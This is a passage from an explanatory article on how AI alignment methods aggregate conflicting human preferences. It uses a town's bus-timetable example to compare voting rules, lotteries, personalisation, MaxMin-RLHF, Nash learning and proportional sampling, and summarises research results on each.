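| 1 | +0.02 |
| 2 | +0.04 |
| 3 | +0.02 |
| 4 | −0.004 |
| 5 | −0.03 |

The sign is right from the fourth answer on, but staff would need well over 100,000 people to detect a difference as small as 0.004. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of answers required per person grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options, and that no method can improve on this rate. Another of their methods varies the number of repeats at random so that most people answer only a few times, but existing data rarely allow even that. For example, the January 2024 dataset from the comparison website LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. The approach also treats consistent answers as a sign of strong preferences, so it would give wrong results if people repeated their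 earlier answers from memory.

Developers who know each judge's type can instead train on unanimous votes. Shirali and colleagues assume that one representative of every type judges each pair, and that the types are equally common. If two types prefer X with odds of 4 to 1 and a third prefers Y with odds of 32 to 1, the odds of a unanimous vote for X against a unanimous vote for Y are 4 × 4 to 32, or 1 to 2. Unanimous votes therefore favour Y, which has the higher average utility even though most types prefer X. The two agree because multiplying the odds is equivalent to adding the differences in utility. In a test with simulated users who liked long, short or medium-length answers, training on unanimous votes raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

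However, the method discards every pair on which the types disagree. Representing the town in proportion would take 11 commuters, 4 daytime users and 5 night workers. If β is 1 on the ten-point scale, all 20 would agree about A and C roughly once in 70 trillion tries. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly on such votes and reliably finds the best average must ignore the disagreements. As a practical alternative, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel the comparisons. This uses all the data, but it requires more training and storage, and enough answers from each type to learn what its members want.

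## Acting on a preference distribution without a lottery

A system that has learned a preference distribution can use it to estimate how each option would affect different people, then choose by a deterministic rule instead of drawing a preference at random. How well this works depends mostly on whether people can each have their own option or must share one. If each resident could have a private timetable, the commuters would take A, the daytime users B and the night workers C. Average utility would be (55 × 6 + 20 × 6 + 25 × 10) / 100, or 7.0, while the best shared timetable, C, reaches only 5.30. No aggregation rule can close this 1.7-point gap, because it results from having to share a timetable.

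### Personalisation

Personalisation means giving each person the outcome that suits her. It can raise average utility a lot even if the system is not very accurate. Suppose the system identifies a resident's group correctly with probability q, and otherwise gives her the favourite timetable of one of the other two groups, each equally often. Average utility is 7.0 when the system is right and about 3.8 when it is wrong, so personalisation beats giving everybody C once q is above roughly 47%. At 80% the average is about 6.4. But some errors do much more harm than others. Mistaking a commuter for a night worker lowers her utility from 6 to 4, while mistaking a night worker for a commuter lowers hers from 10 to 0.

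To personalise, a system needs some information about each person. Brodkey and colleagues point out that chatbots with user accounts often have custom instructions, settings and a memory of past conversations. The system also needs enough answers from similar people. In Brodkey and colleagues' analysis, the error bound for a group is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of its members in the sample. In a sample of 10,000 people, a group that makes up a quarter of users has 2,500 members and one that makes up 1% has 100, so the bound is about five times as large for the smaller group. Small minorities are therefore the hardest to personalise for, although they also lose the most from a single utility function.

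Personalisation can also confirm people in their existing views. A resident who works late twice a week may look like a commuter in the data, so the system only shows her peak-hour services. She never gets a chance to choose a night bus, and her choices then seem to prove the system right. Persuasion can also entrench views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which opinionated advice from language models affected users' later judgments, and argues that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation. If a chatbot gives commuters the case for A and night workers the case for C, each group may be happier with its answers but less able to understand the other's position when the council next has to pick a timetable.

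### Showing, steering and matching

Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways a language model could represent people who disagree. Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether the town should run night buses.

An Overton-pluralistic model would present every reasonable answer and omit the rest. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Everyone can get the same response, without any random choice, and nobody has to guess who is asking. This suits requests for advice, but someone still has to decide what is reasonable. A poorly chosen range can also create false balance by giving a fringe view as much space as a common one. Stating how much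 support each view has would help, although Sorensen and colleagues noted in 2024 that models were bad at this. A learned preference distribution could supply some of the figures.

A steerably pluralistic model answers from a perspective it is told to take, such as a culture, a political philosophy or a particular value. A night worker could ask for the strongest case for her side, and a councillor could ask for each side in turn. Because users can state the perspective, the system doesn't have to infer it from their behaviour. Developers still have to decide which perspectives to allow. Broad labels can also produce stereotypes. A model that answers "as a night worker" may leave out the nurse who drives to work and would rather have quiet streets.

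A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. It picks its answers by chance, so it is already a kind of lottery. Researchers could use it to try out a survey before paying for real respondents, but they have to choose the population first, and the right choice for a general chatbot isn't obvious. A harmful opinion held by 10% of the population would appear in 10% of the answers unless developers exclude it as unreasonable. Sorensen and colleagues report initial evidence that standard alignment training makes models worse at matching populations in this way, which fits the earlier account of preference collapse.

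A written answer can present the cases for A, B and C. But the town can run only one timetable, so the council still needs a rule for choosing it.

### Four rules for the shared timetable

Sorensen and colleagues recommend reporting separate objectives separately, and combining them only through an explicit function that others can question. If we treat each group's utility as an objective, the first step is to drop any timetable that another one beats for some group without being worse for any. That eliminates nothing here, because each timetable is some group's favourite. The council therefore has to decide how to trade one group's utility against another's. Here is how four rules do it:

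| Rule | A: more peak buses | B: balanced | C: night buses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 4.30 | 4.95 | 5.30 | C |
| Maximin (lowest utility) | 0 | 4 | 3 | B |
| Nash welfare (shown as a geometric mean) | 0 | 4.90 | 4.75 | B |
| Average minus half the standard deviation | 3.04 | 4.62 | 3.93 | B |

A council that uses **average utility** values a point equally whoever receives it. If it moves from B to C, each commuter loses 1 point and each daytime user loses 3, a total loss of 115. Each night worker gains 6, a total gain of 150. The council prefers C to B because the total gain is larger than the total loss.

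With **maximin**, the council gives absolute priority to whoever is worst off. It won't move from B to C because the lowest utility would fall from 4 to 3, and the night workers' 150 points don't affect the decision. If it applies the rule to the average utility of each group, it also has to decide how to divide the town into groups. If it treats the whole town as one group, maximin is the same as maximizing average utility, and the council chooses C.

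**Nash welfare**, named after John Nash, is the product of everyone's utilities. The table gives the hundredth root of that product, which ranks the timetables in the same order. Proportional changes matter under this rule, so doubling one resident's utility exactly makes up for halving another's. Moving from B to C multiplies each commuter's utility by 0.8, each daytime user's by 0.5 and each night worker's by 2.5. Across all hundred residents, the product is about 25 times as large under B as under C. A single resident with a utility of 0 makes the product 0, and A has 25 such residents.

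Nash welfare partly solves the problem of a common scale. If we multiply all of one resident's utilities by ten, every timetable's product becomes ten times as large and the ranking stays the same. But the ranking does depend on the zero point. If we add 4 to every utility in the town, the geometric means become 8.92 for B and 8.96 for C, so C wins. The same change would not affect a ranking by average utility. A council that uses Nash welfare therefore has to say what a utility of 0 stands for, such as having no bus service.

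The last rule subtracts a multiple of the **spread**, measured by the standard deviation, from average utility. The standard deviation is 2.51 for A, 0.67 for B and 2.74 for C. C wins if the multiple is below about 0.17, and B wins if it is higher. The multiple is the number of points of average utility the council would give up to lower the standard deviation by one point. But the standard deviation also rises when people who are already doing well gain more. Suppose a faster night bus raised each night worker's utility under C from 10 to 12 and affected nobody else. C's average would rise to 5.80 and its standard deviation to 3.60. With a multiple of 1, its score would fall from 2.56 to 2.20, although some residents gained and none lost. A council that uses this rule should keep the multiple small or check for such cases.

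Three of the four rules choose B, but that isn't a strong argument for B because all three protect people with low utilities in some way. Someone who rejects that protection in one rule will usually reject it in the others.

### Risk-averse scoring

A reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each answer allows a similar rule in training. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean. For a normal distribution, that is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. Suppose a harmful but informative answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but the refusal scores higher under this rule, at −0.7 against −3.7.

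Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data described earlier, measuring how often a model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. With the categorical model, risk-averse scoring cut the rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66.2%. With the mean-and-variance model, the rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3% and accuracy fell from 68.4% to 66.4%. Without risk-averse scoring, both models did worse than the standard reward model's 25.1%, so the improvement came from using the spread and not merely from learning it. Compared with the standard model, the risk-averse categorical model had about half the rate of harmful preferences and was 2 percentage points less accurate. The researchers tested only the scores and did not train a chatbot on them.

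Risk aversion works here because the disputed answers were often dangerous, but it works badly when an answer is disputed because a minority needs it. In the earlier Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant raises average utility by 3.2, but the bottom 1% of the distribution consists of high-income users, who lose 1 unit, so a risk-averse system would leave the grant out. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation (8.4) from the average also excludes the grant if the multiple is above about 0.38.

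Designers also have to choose the percentile. In the town, scoring each timetable by its bottom 1% gives 0, 4 and 3, the same scores as maximin, so B wins. Scoring by the median resident gives 6, 5 and 4, so A wins.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied maximin to the training of language models. They began with what they call an impossibility result about ordinary RLHF. Imagine training one model only on a group's own preferences and another on everybody's, using a single reward model. The alignment gap is how much worse the shared model does by the group's own standards. They prove that for group u, this gap is at least

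constant × (sum over groups k of η(k) × diversity(u, k))

where η(k) is group k's share of the feedback. The diversity of two groups measures how far apart their choice probabilities are, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every pair of groups in the town had the same diversity d, the sum would be 0.45d for the commuters, 0.80d for the daytime users and 0.75d for the night workers. The bound is therefore higher for small groups and for groups with unusual preferences.

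The theorem shows that one reward model can't serve conflicting groups as well as separate models could. Maximin can't either if everyone still has to share one model, and it only changes which groups bear the loss.

Chakraborty and colleagues first use a two-step algorithm like Chajewska and Koller's to sort people into groups and train a reward model for each group. Then, at each step of training the language model, they find the group with the lowest expected reward and adjust the model in that group's favour. This requires comparing reward levels between groups, but as the previous section explained, people's comparisons don't determine those levels.

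The first experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% wanted positive reviews and a minority of 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the maximin version produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was a fairly easy test because the same review could satisfy both groups.

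The second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and three pairs of groups with conflicting preferences. In the first pair, a single reward model's accuracy for the smaller group dropped from 70.4% to 42.0% as the ratio of the larger group to the smaller one rose from 1:1 to 10:1. The next table shows how often the trained models' answers beat the original Tulu2-7B's, judged by the smaller group's preferences.

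| Pair of groups | One reward model, 1:1 | One reward model, 10:1 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52.0% | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| Second | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| Third | 52.6% | 45.0% | 55.6% |

At 10:1, the larger groups did slightly better under maximin than under ordinary RLHF. Chakraborty and colleagues report that maximin improved the win rate for minorities by over 33%, which matches the relative increase from 45.1% to 60.0% in the first pair. But the annotators whose answers trained the group reward models were split evenly, so the 1:1 column may be the fairer comparison. The gains there are 2 to 8 percentage points. The evaluation used 50 prompts, and if each figure comes from about 50 comparisons, chance alone would typically move it by 7 points. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and also evaluated the results, with no human judges. The experiment is better evidence that ordinary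 RLHF neglects small groups than that maximin fixes the problem for real people.

### Guarantees for every group

Maximin provides a guarantee only for the worst-off group. Brodkey and colleagues (2026) developed Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, which provides one simultaneously for every group on a list that developers choose in advance. The groups can overlap. With enough data, no group would, on average, much prefer any fixed way of answering, including one that mixes answers at random, to what the system gives its members.

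If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, this also limits each group's distortion ratio, measured against the best fixed way of answering for that group alone. The limit approaches the one Gölz and colleagues proved for whole populations. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer and the system is free to give it, the ratio approaches 1. The method's better result in the coffee experiment described earlier is consistent with this.

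The main difficulty is that groups overlap. A night worker may also be a wheelchair user and a parent, but she receives only one answer. Training a separate system for every combination of 20 groups could require more than a million systems. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one running estimate per group, combine the estimates that apply to each person, and update them from that person's single comparison. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. The system also needs less data if it asks about answers it is likely to give. With 100 possible answers, this reduces one factor in the data requirement from 4,950 to 99.

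The guarantee depends on giving different people different answers, so it doesn't apply to a single timetable. Under C, the ratios are 1.5 for commuters, 2 for daytime users and 1 for night workers. Under B, they are 1.2, 1 and 2.5. If the council picked the timetable with the lowest worst-group ratio, it would run C, even though maximin selects B. Maximin compares how well off people are, while distortion compares what they get with what they could have had. Night workers have 4 points under B, more than daytime users have under C, but they are much further from their best option.

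### Letting models of people vote

A designer can also build a model of each person and have the models vote on each decision, so people don't have to answer a new survey every time.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, tried this with data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should hit when it can't avoid a fatal accident. They had about 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, or 14 per person. Their system works in four steps:

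1. People compare pairs of outcomes, described by features such as the number of victims and their ages.
2. The system learns how much weight each person gives to each feature.
3. It combines the individual models into one summary model, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million of them.
4. When a dilemma arises, it uses the summary model to predict how the population would rank the available outcomes, and applies a voting rule.

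Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in the last step. The summary model gives each outcome a typical utility plus random variation that follows the same bell curve for every outcome. The outcome with the highest typical utility wins or ties for first under all the common voting rules. Under the Borda count or Copeland's rule, removing losing options also never changes the winner.

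These convenient properties come from step 3, which replaced a million different models with one function. Real populations don't reliably have them. In the version of the town where the daytime users rank the timetables B, C, A, Copeland's rule selects A and the Borda count selects B. A summary model would hide that conflict. Noothigattu and colleagues report that simulations validated the learning and summary steps, which shows that the system can approximate people's votes, but not that a car should follow them.

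*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that, according to one of its creators, the Moral Machine was originally meant only to describe people's preferences, and asks how anyone would know that a decision based on them is moral. Noothigattu and colleagues defend their system by saying that ethicists have argued about the right principles for centuries without agreeing, and that the system would act only when no technical measure could avoid the accident and no legal rule settled the matter. In a related project on kidney exchange, Freedman and colleagues used 289 people's choices to weight types of patient and break ties between equally large sets of transplants. Noothigattu and colleagues object that if people favour a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much.

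A smaller project had the people affected build the models themselves. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Staff matched donations by hand, often by convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to needier places would be fairer but could mean longer drives for volunteers. Lee and colleagues mention a warning from Boston, which dropped software for scheduling school start times after residents objected. The software's designers had tried to reduce racial disparities but had overlooked other things residents cared about.

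Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff compared pairs of possible deliveries that differed in features such as distance, local poverty and the time since the last donation. A program learned a model from each person's answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and then chose whichever model represented them better. For each donation, every model ranks all the recipients, and the system combines the rankings with a Borda count. Staff see the top recommendations with each one's score, its average rank among each type of participant and its most notable features, and they make the final decision.

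When Lee and colleagues tested the system on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs, and they saw the combined system as fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. The Borda count tends to select broadly acceptable options, which suits this setting fairly well because a charity that relies on volunteers has reason to avoid decisions that some of them strongly oppose.

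But only 23 people started the project, and 15 completed every individual session. They were volunteers, and all but one were white. The people who eat the food, who perhaps had the most at stake, had no models. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew nothing about the delivery process and that the charity didn't have their contact details, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. The researchers also found that how participants built their models could influence the beliefs they expressed.

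Detailed models of individuals don't protect a minority if the voting rule discards most of the detail. Even with a perfect model of every resident, a Borda count would still select A, and the night workers would get nothing. If the system instead averaged utilities from the same models, it would select C.

Residents could also influence the result by training their models dishonestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 20 daytime users falsely claimed to like A least, the count would select B, the option they wanted.

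## How sampling from a preference distribution changes choices

If the council drew one resident at random each month and ran the timetable she ranked first, the daytime users would gain nothing by lying about A. This rule, called random dictatorship, is the simplest way to sample from a preference distribution, because when every resident is equally likely to be drawn, the chance of picking a preference equals the share of residents who hold it.

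### Drawing a preference in proportion to its share

The system draws one preference from the distribution, with a probability equal to that preference's share of the population. It then chooses the available option that ranks highest under that preference. In the town, it chooses A with a probability of 55%, B with 20% and C with 25%. A commuter's expected utility is 0.55 × 6 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.25 × 4, or 5.3. The same calculation gives 4.7 for a daytime user and 3.3 for a night worker.

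Compared with always running A, the draw lowers each commuter's expected utility by 0.7 and each daytime user's by 0.3, and raises each night worker's by 3.3. Average utility rises from 4.30 to 4.68. But always running B gives an average of 4.95, and it gives night workers 4, more than they can expect from the draw. No lottery can have a higher average than the best single timetable, because a lottery's average is a weighted average of the three timetables' averages, 4.30, 4.95 and 5.30. A council that can measure average utility and cares about nothing else therefore has no reason to use a lottery.

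The draw does need much less information, because it uses only first choices, so nobody has to put utilities on a common scale or choose weights. It also adapts when the options change. If a shortage of drivers rules out C, a night worker who is drawn gets B, her second choice, and the probabilities become 55% for A and 45% for B. Adding near-copies of A changed the Borda winner in an earlier example, but under the draw A and its copies still have a combined probability of 55%.

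Ignoring everything below the first choice also has a drawback. Suppose another town is split in half. Each half rates its own favourite timetable 10 and the other half's favourite 0, while everyone rates a compromise 9. The draw never selects the compromise, so everyone can expect an average rating of 5 from the draw and would rather have the compromise for certain.

### Why nobody gains by misreporting

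A resident's answer matters only if the council draws her. The council then runs the option she named, so she should name her real favourite. If a night worker names B instead of her favourite, C, she moves one percentage point of probability from C to B, which lowers her expected utility by 0.06.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a deterministic rule can select any of three or more options and isn't a dictatorship, someone will sometimes do better by lying about their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that the theorem still applies to rules learned by neural networks, although developers can measure how often manipulation succeeds and train against it. In 1977, Gibbard extended the analysis to rules that use chance. He showed that with three or more options and no restriction on people's preferences,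 random dictatorships are the only rules that never reward lying and always choose an option whenever everybody ranks it first.

Under the Borda count, the daytime users can make B win instead of A by falsely ranking A last. The commuters could respond by falsely ranking B last. If between 11 and 39 of them did so, A would win again. If all 55 did, the Borda scores would be 0.55 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.63 for C, so the town would run C, the timetable that both groups like least.

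Random dictatorship protects against false answers but not fake residents. Registering 25 fake night workers raises C's probability from 25% to 40%. The council also has to set everyone's chance of being drawn before it sees the answers.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, extend these results to AI systems that make many choices between two options. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the options. A random dictatorship draws one person and uses the model that person would consider ideal. They prove that honest reporting is always best under this rule, and under any rule that settles each choice by a vote in which extra support for an option never lowers its chance of being chosen. Gibbard's uniqueness result doesn't apply here because the assumption about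 features restricts what people can prefer.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model, rather than one per person, can match a random dictatorship's expected welfare for everyone, either exactly or as closely as the designer likes. The model answers probabilistically instead of drawing a person at random. Only each person's average welfare over all the choices has to match, so on a particular question the model may favour an option more or less often than the random dictatorship would.

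Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF on pooled comparisons has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as picking a random annotator for each question and following her choice. When annotators make no errors, they gain nothing by lying. The account of RLHF as a Borda count, which rewards lying, describes a different use of the scores. Their result applies to a model that chooses between two options at a time, with the probabilities it learned, on the same mix of questions that it trained on. It doesn't cover a system that has to pick one timetable out of three, or one that developers push hard towards its highest score.

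A random dictatorship can produce a bad outcome even when everyone answers honestly. If a small group has an enormous stake and everyone else mildly disagrees, it usually follows the mild preference, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to the proportion of achievable welfare it can lose. They also calculated its effects using people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The loss was limited in all four datasets, and when people's choices were nearly free of error, welfare varied less from person to person than under the other methods they compared.

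Even so, in the chatbot data from 2,387 annotators, some people did worse than if the model had chosen between answers by tossing a coin. This also happened with pooled RLHF and with the model that had the highest average welfare. Setting a minimum welfare level for each person removed the worst losses, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose. These results are based on preferences the researchers fitted to past choices, so they don't show how people would react to using such a chatbot.

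### Lotteries with other aims

A lottery picks a timetable at random. To compare two lotteries, we draw one timetable from each and calculate the majority margin, which is the share of residents who prefer the first timetable minus the share who prefer the second. A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is at least zero.

In the town, timetable A beats each of the other two by majority, so any lottery that sometimes selects B or C loses to A on average. The maximal lottery therefore always selects A, and the night workers get nothing, as they would under majority rule.

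A maximal lottery chooses at random among several options when majority preferences form a cycle, as in the earlier example of a town with three equal groups that rank the timetables A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. If the council always ran the same timetable, two thirds of residents would prefer a specific alternative. The maximal lottery gives each timetable a probability of one third. Compared with any fixed timetable, it is equally likely to draw one that a majority prefers, one that a majority likes less, or the same timetable.

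The probabilities match the shares of first choices here only because the groups are the same size. If the groups instead made up 40%, 35% and 25% of the town, A would beat B by 30 percentage points, B would beat C by 50, and C would beat A by 20. In a three-way circle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the maximal lottery would give A 50%, B 20% and C 30%. It would select B least often, even though B is the favourite of 35% of residents and C of only 25%.

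A council could also look for the lottery with the highest expected utility for the worst-off group. In the original town, that lottery gives A a probability of 5/24, B 1/2 and C 7/24. Every group's expected utility is then 118/24, or about 4.92. No lottery does better. With weights of 9/12 on the commuters' utility, 1/12 on the daytime users' and 2/12 on the night workers', the weighted average is 4.92 for each of the three timetables and therefore for every lottery over them. A lottery that gave every group more than 4.92 would have a higher weighted average, so no such lottery exists.

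| Rule | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Commuters | Daytime users | Night workers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional draw | 55% | 20% | 25% | 5.30 | 4.70 | 3.30 | 4.68 |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 4.30 |
| Best for the worst-off group | 21% | 50% | 29% | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Always B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 4.95 |

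Timetable B, the best fixed choice for the worst-off group, guarantees only 4, so the lottery raises the minimum expected utility by 0.92 while lowering average utility by just 0.03. The gain is only in expectation, and the night workers still get 0 in any month when the draw selects A. Unlike the proportional draw, this lottery also requires information about how the groups' utilities compare, since its probabilities change if the council puts those utilities on a different scale.

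### Nash learning as a trained maximal lottery

A town can calculate a maximal lottery from three numbers, but a chatbot has too many possible answers to list. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adapts the idea to language models. Developers train a preference model instead of a reward model. It takes two answers to the same prompt and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then treat training as a game in which two policies each produce an answer, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can raise its payoff by changing how it answers.

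For a fixed list of answers and no other constraint, the equilibrium policy is the maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that, for open-ended text, developers approximate this lottery through self-play, training the policy against opponents generated from its earlier versions. Because the preference model doesn't have to place all answers on one scale, it can represent a cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

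Nash learning can be as one-sided as RLHF when majority preferences don't form a circle, though people sometimes present it as a way to respect disagreement. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two options that almost tie. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, both methods always choose the option with slightly more support. A small shift in opinion can then reverse the policy completely. If six commuters in the town came to prefer B to A, B would beat A by 51 to 49, and the maximal lottery would switch from always choosing A to always choosing B. The proportional draw would shift only six percentage points of probability from A to B.

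In practice, developers usually do include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the game then has exactly one equilibrium, which economists call a quantal response equilibrium. Each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(v / w), where v is its chance of being preferred to an answer from the equilibrium policy and w is the weight on the penalty. If the starting policy gives each timetable the same chance, the results for the town are:

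| Weight on the penalty, w | A: more peak buses | B: balanced | C: night buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 35% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 37% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 0.7% | almost 0% |

The policy does mix options, but the proportions depend on how strongly developers tie it to the starting model. At w = 1, the night buses run slightly more often than their 25% share of first choices. At w = 0.1, they run in about one month out of 25. Variety in a Nash-trained model's output is therefore weak evidence that the model reflects the public's views in proportion.

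### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues, whose account of preference collapse appeared earlier, propose a correction to RLHF itself. They keep the reward model but replace the usual penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. The policy then maximises

(expected score) + (entropy)

Suppose 51% of people prefer the first of two answers, so the fitted scores differ by ln(51/49), or about 0.04. If the second answer's score is 0, a policy that always gives the first answer has an average score of 0.04 and an entropy of 0, for a total of 0.04. A policy that splits its answers 51 to 49 has a total of about 0.71, which is the maximum. In general, the policy with the highest total gives each answer with probability proportional to exp(its score). Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching and prove that, apart from terms that don't affect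 the result, entropy with a weight of exactly 1 is the only addition that produces it. They assume that the policy can take any form and that training reaches the optimum.

With three or more options, the policy matches the reward model but not necessarily the public. In the town, it produces the same 46–40–14 split as the earlier RLHF policy with k = 1, while residents' first choices split 55–20–25. The correction stops training from exaggerating the scores, but it can't recover information about preferences that the scores omit.

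The first version of preference matching also caused problems with real text, because nearly all of the vast number of possible word strings are nonsense, and a bonus for spreading probability can favour them. Xiao and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is generally low for natural text. A small language model, OPT-1.3B, had a perplexity of about 7 after standard RLHF and 2,344 after this version of preference matching. They fixed the problem with a conditional version that heavily penalises meaningless text and applies preference matching only to the rest.

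In 2024 tests, the conditional version reduced the gap between the trained policy and the reward model's probabilities from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for the larger Llama-2-7B. The tests didn't compare the policy's answers with the views of an actual population.

Xiao and colleagues intend preference matching only for questions of opinion. If 10% of residents are wrong about when the last bus leaves, a chatbot shouldn't give the wrong time in 10% of its answers.

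### Sampling when the shares are unknown

A proportional draw requires the share of people who rank each option first, which anonymous comparisons don't reveal. Kim and colleagues therefore use upper limits. Everyone who ranks A first must prefer it to both B and C, so A's share of first choices can't exceed its lowest share of support against either one. In the town, the limits are 55% for A, 45% for B and 25% for C. They add up to 125%, so the method divides each by 1.25 and selects A with a probability of 44%, B with 36% and C with 20%.

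The same number implies that each timetable gets at least 1/1.25, or 80%, of the probability it would get from a proportional draw, whatever the true first choices are. Developers can calculate this figure from the comparisons alone. Average utility in the town is 4.73, slightly higher than under the exact draw, because the uncertainty happens to favour the compromise. The method also limits what a group can gain by lying. Night workers couldn't raise C's probability above 25%, whatever they claimed about the other timetables.

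The guarantee can be much weaker with many options. Kim and colleagues prove that with M options, no method that uses only such comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M of the proportional probability, or 10% of it for 20 options.

The method was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The test measured proportionality by dividing each film's probability of selection by the share of people who ranked it first, then taking the lowest result. Exact proportionality would give 1. The method scored 0.49, while RLHF and Nash learning both scored 0 because they never selected some people's favourites. But people preferred the method's selections to a film picked at random only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning.

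Developers can choose a point between these extremes by multiplying each upper limit u by exp(βu) before converting the limits to probabilities. In the town, with β = 10, A is chosen 76% of the time, B 23% and C 2%, and with a very large β, A is chosen every time. In the film test, at β = 1, a group that lied strategically raised its favourite's probability by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 6.1 points under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning.

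Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and compared it with a version trained by DPO. The win rate in the next table is the share of comparisons in which the evaluators preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Test | Win rate, proportional method | Win rate, DPO | Proportionality, proportional method | Proportionality, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
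| Favourite colours | 62% | 86% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Level of expertise | 76% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Style of answer | 84% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

In the colour test, which had 1,000 simulated evaluators and ten possible answers, the method lost 24 percentage points of win rate, and at least one colour still got only about 9% of its proportional probability. The differences were small in the other two tests. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the answers, which added noise. Kim and colleagues describe their findings as initial evidence that the method works at larger scale. The film test used real people's rankings, but no test measured whether people who saw the sampled answers liked them.

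### Guessing for a user the system doesn't know

In an individual decision, people don't have to share one outcome, so sampling loses much of its appeal. Suppose the town's journey-planning app can show each new user only one set of departures and doesn't know which group she belongs to. If it always shows A, it matches the first choice of 55% of users. If it samples, it matches only when it happens to draw the user's own first choice, which has a probability of 0.55² + 0.20² + 0.25², or 40.5%.

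Sampling can match the spread of preferences across the population without giving each person what she wants. The app shows a group's favourite more often when that group is larger, but 45% of its guesses are options less likely to be right than C. The same reasoning applies to any goal that is an average over users, so an app designed to maximise average utility would always show C.

Sampling does better than always showing A when the app gets several tries. Three independent draws would include the user's favourite at least once in about 74% of cases, compared with 55% for showing A three times. But showing A, B and C in turn would succeed every time. When there are few options and the system can list them, choosing deliberately is better than sampling at random.

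Sampling makes more sense when there are too many possibilities to list. Halpern and colleagues, in their work on pairwise calibration, describe how developers can draw one reward model from the weighted set for each request and use the policy trained on it. The researchers recommend this for creative work such as stories and images, where ordinary training tends to produce the same few high-scoring results. However, sampling from a small set can exclude some options entirely. The two-ranking set described earlier predicts the town's comparisons well, but sampling from it would choose A 75% of the time, C 25% of the time and never B.

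### Per answer, per person or per period

Designers also have to decide how long each draw should last. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that drawing a new person for every question has the same expected effect as following one person on all of them, but the actual results can be very different. If a system makes 1,000 separate draws with the town's percentages, night workers' preferences will determine the answers to about 250 questions, usually within about 14 either way. If it makes a single draw for all 1,000 questions, there is a 75% chance that their preferences will determine none of the answers.

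A chatbot that draws a new preference for every answer can therefore represent the population quite closely over many conversations, but it may contradict itself within one. If a resident asks twice which timetable the town should adopt, she has a 59.5% chance of getting two different recommendations. Drawing once per person and storing the result makes the chatbot consistent for her, but it leaves 59.5% of people permanently assigned to a timetable other than their favourite, unless they can change it.

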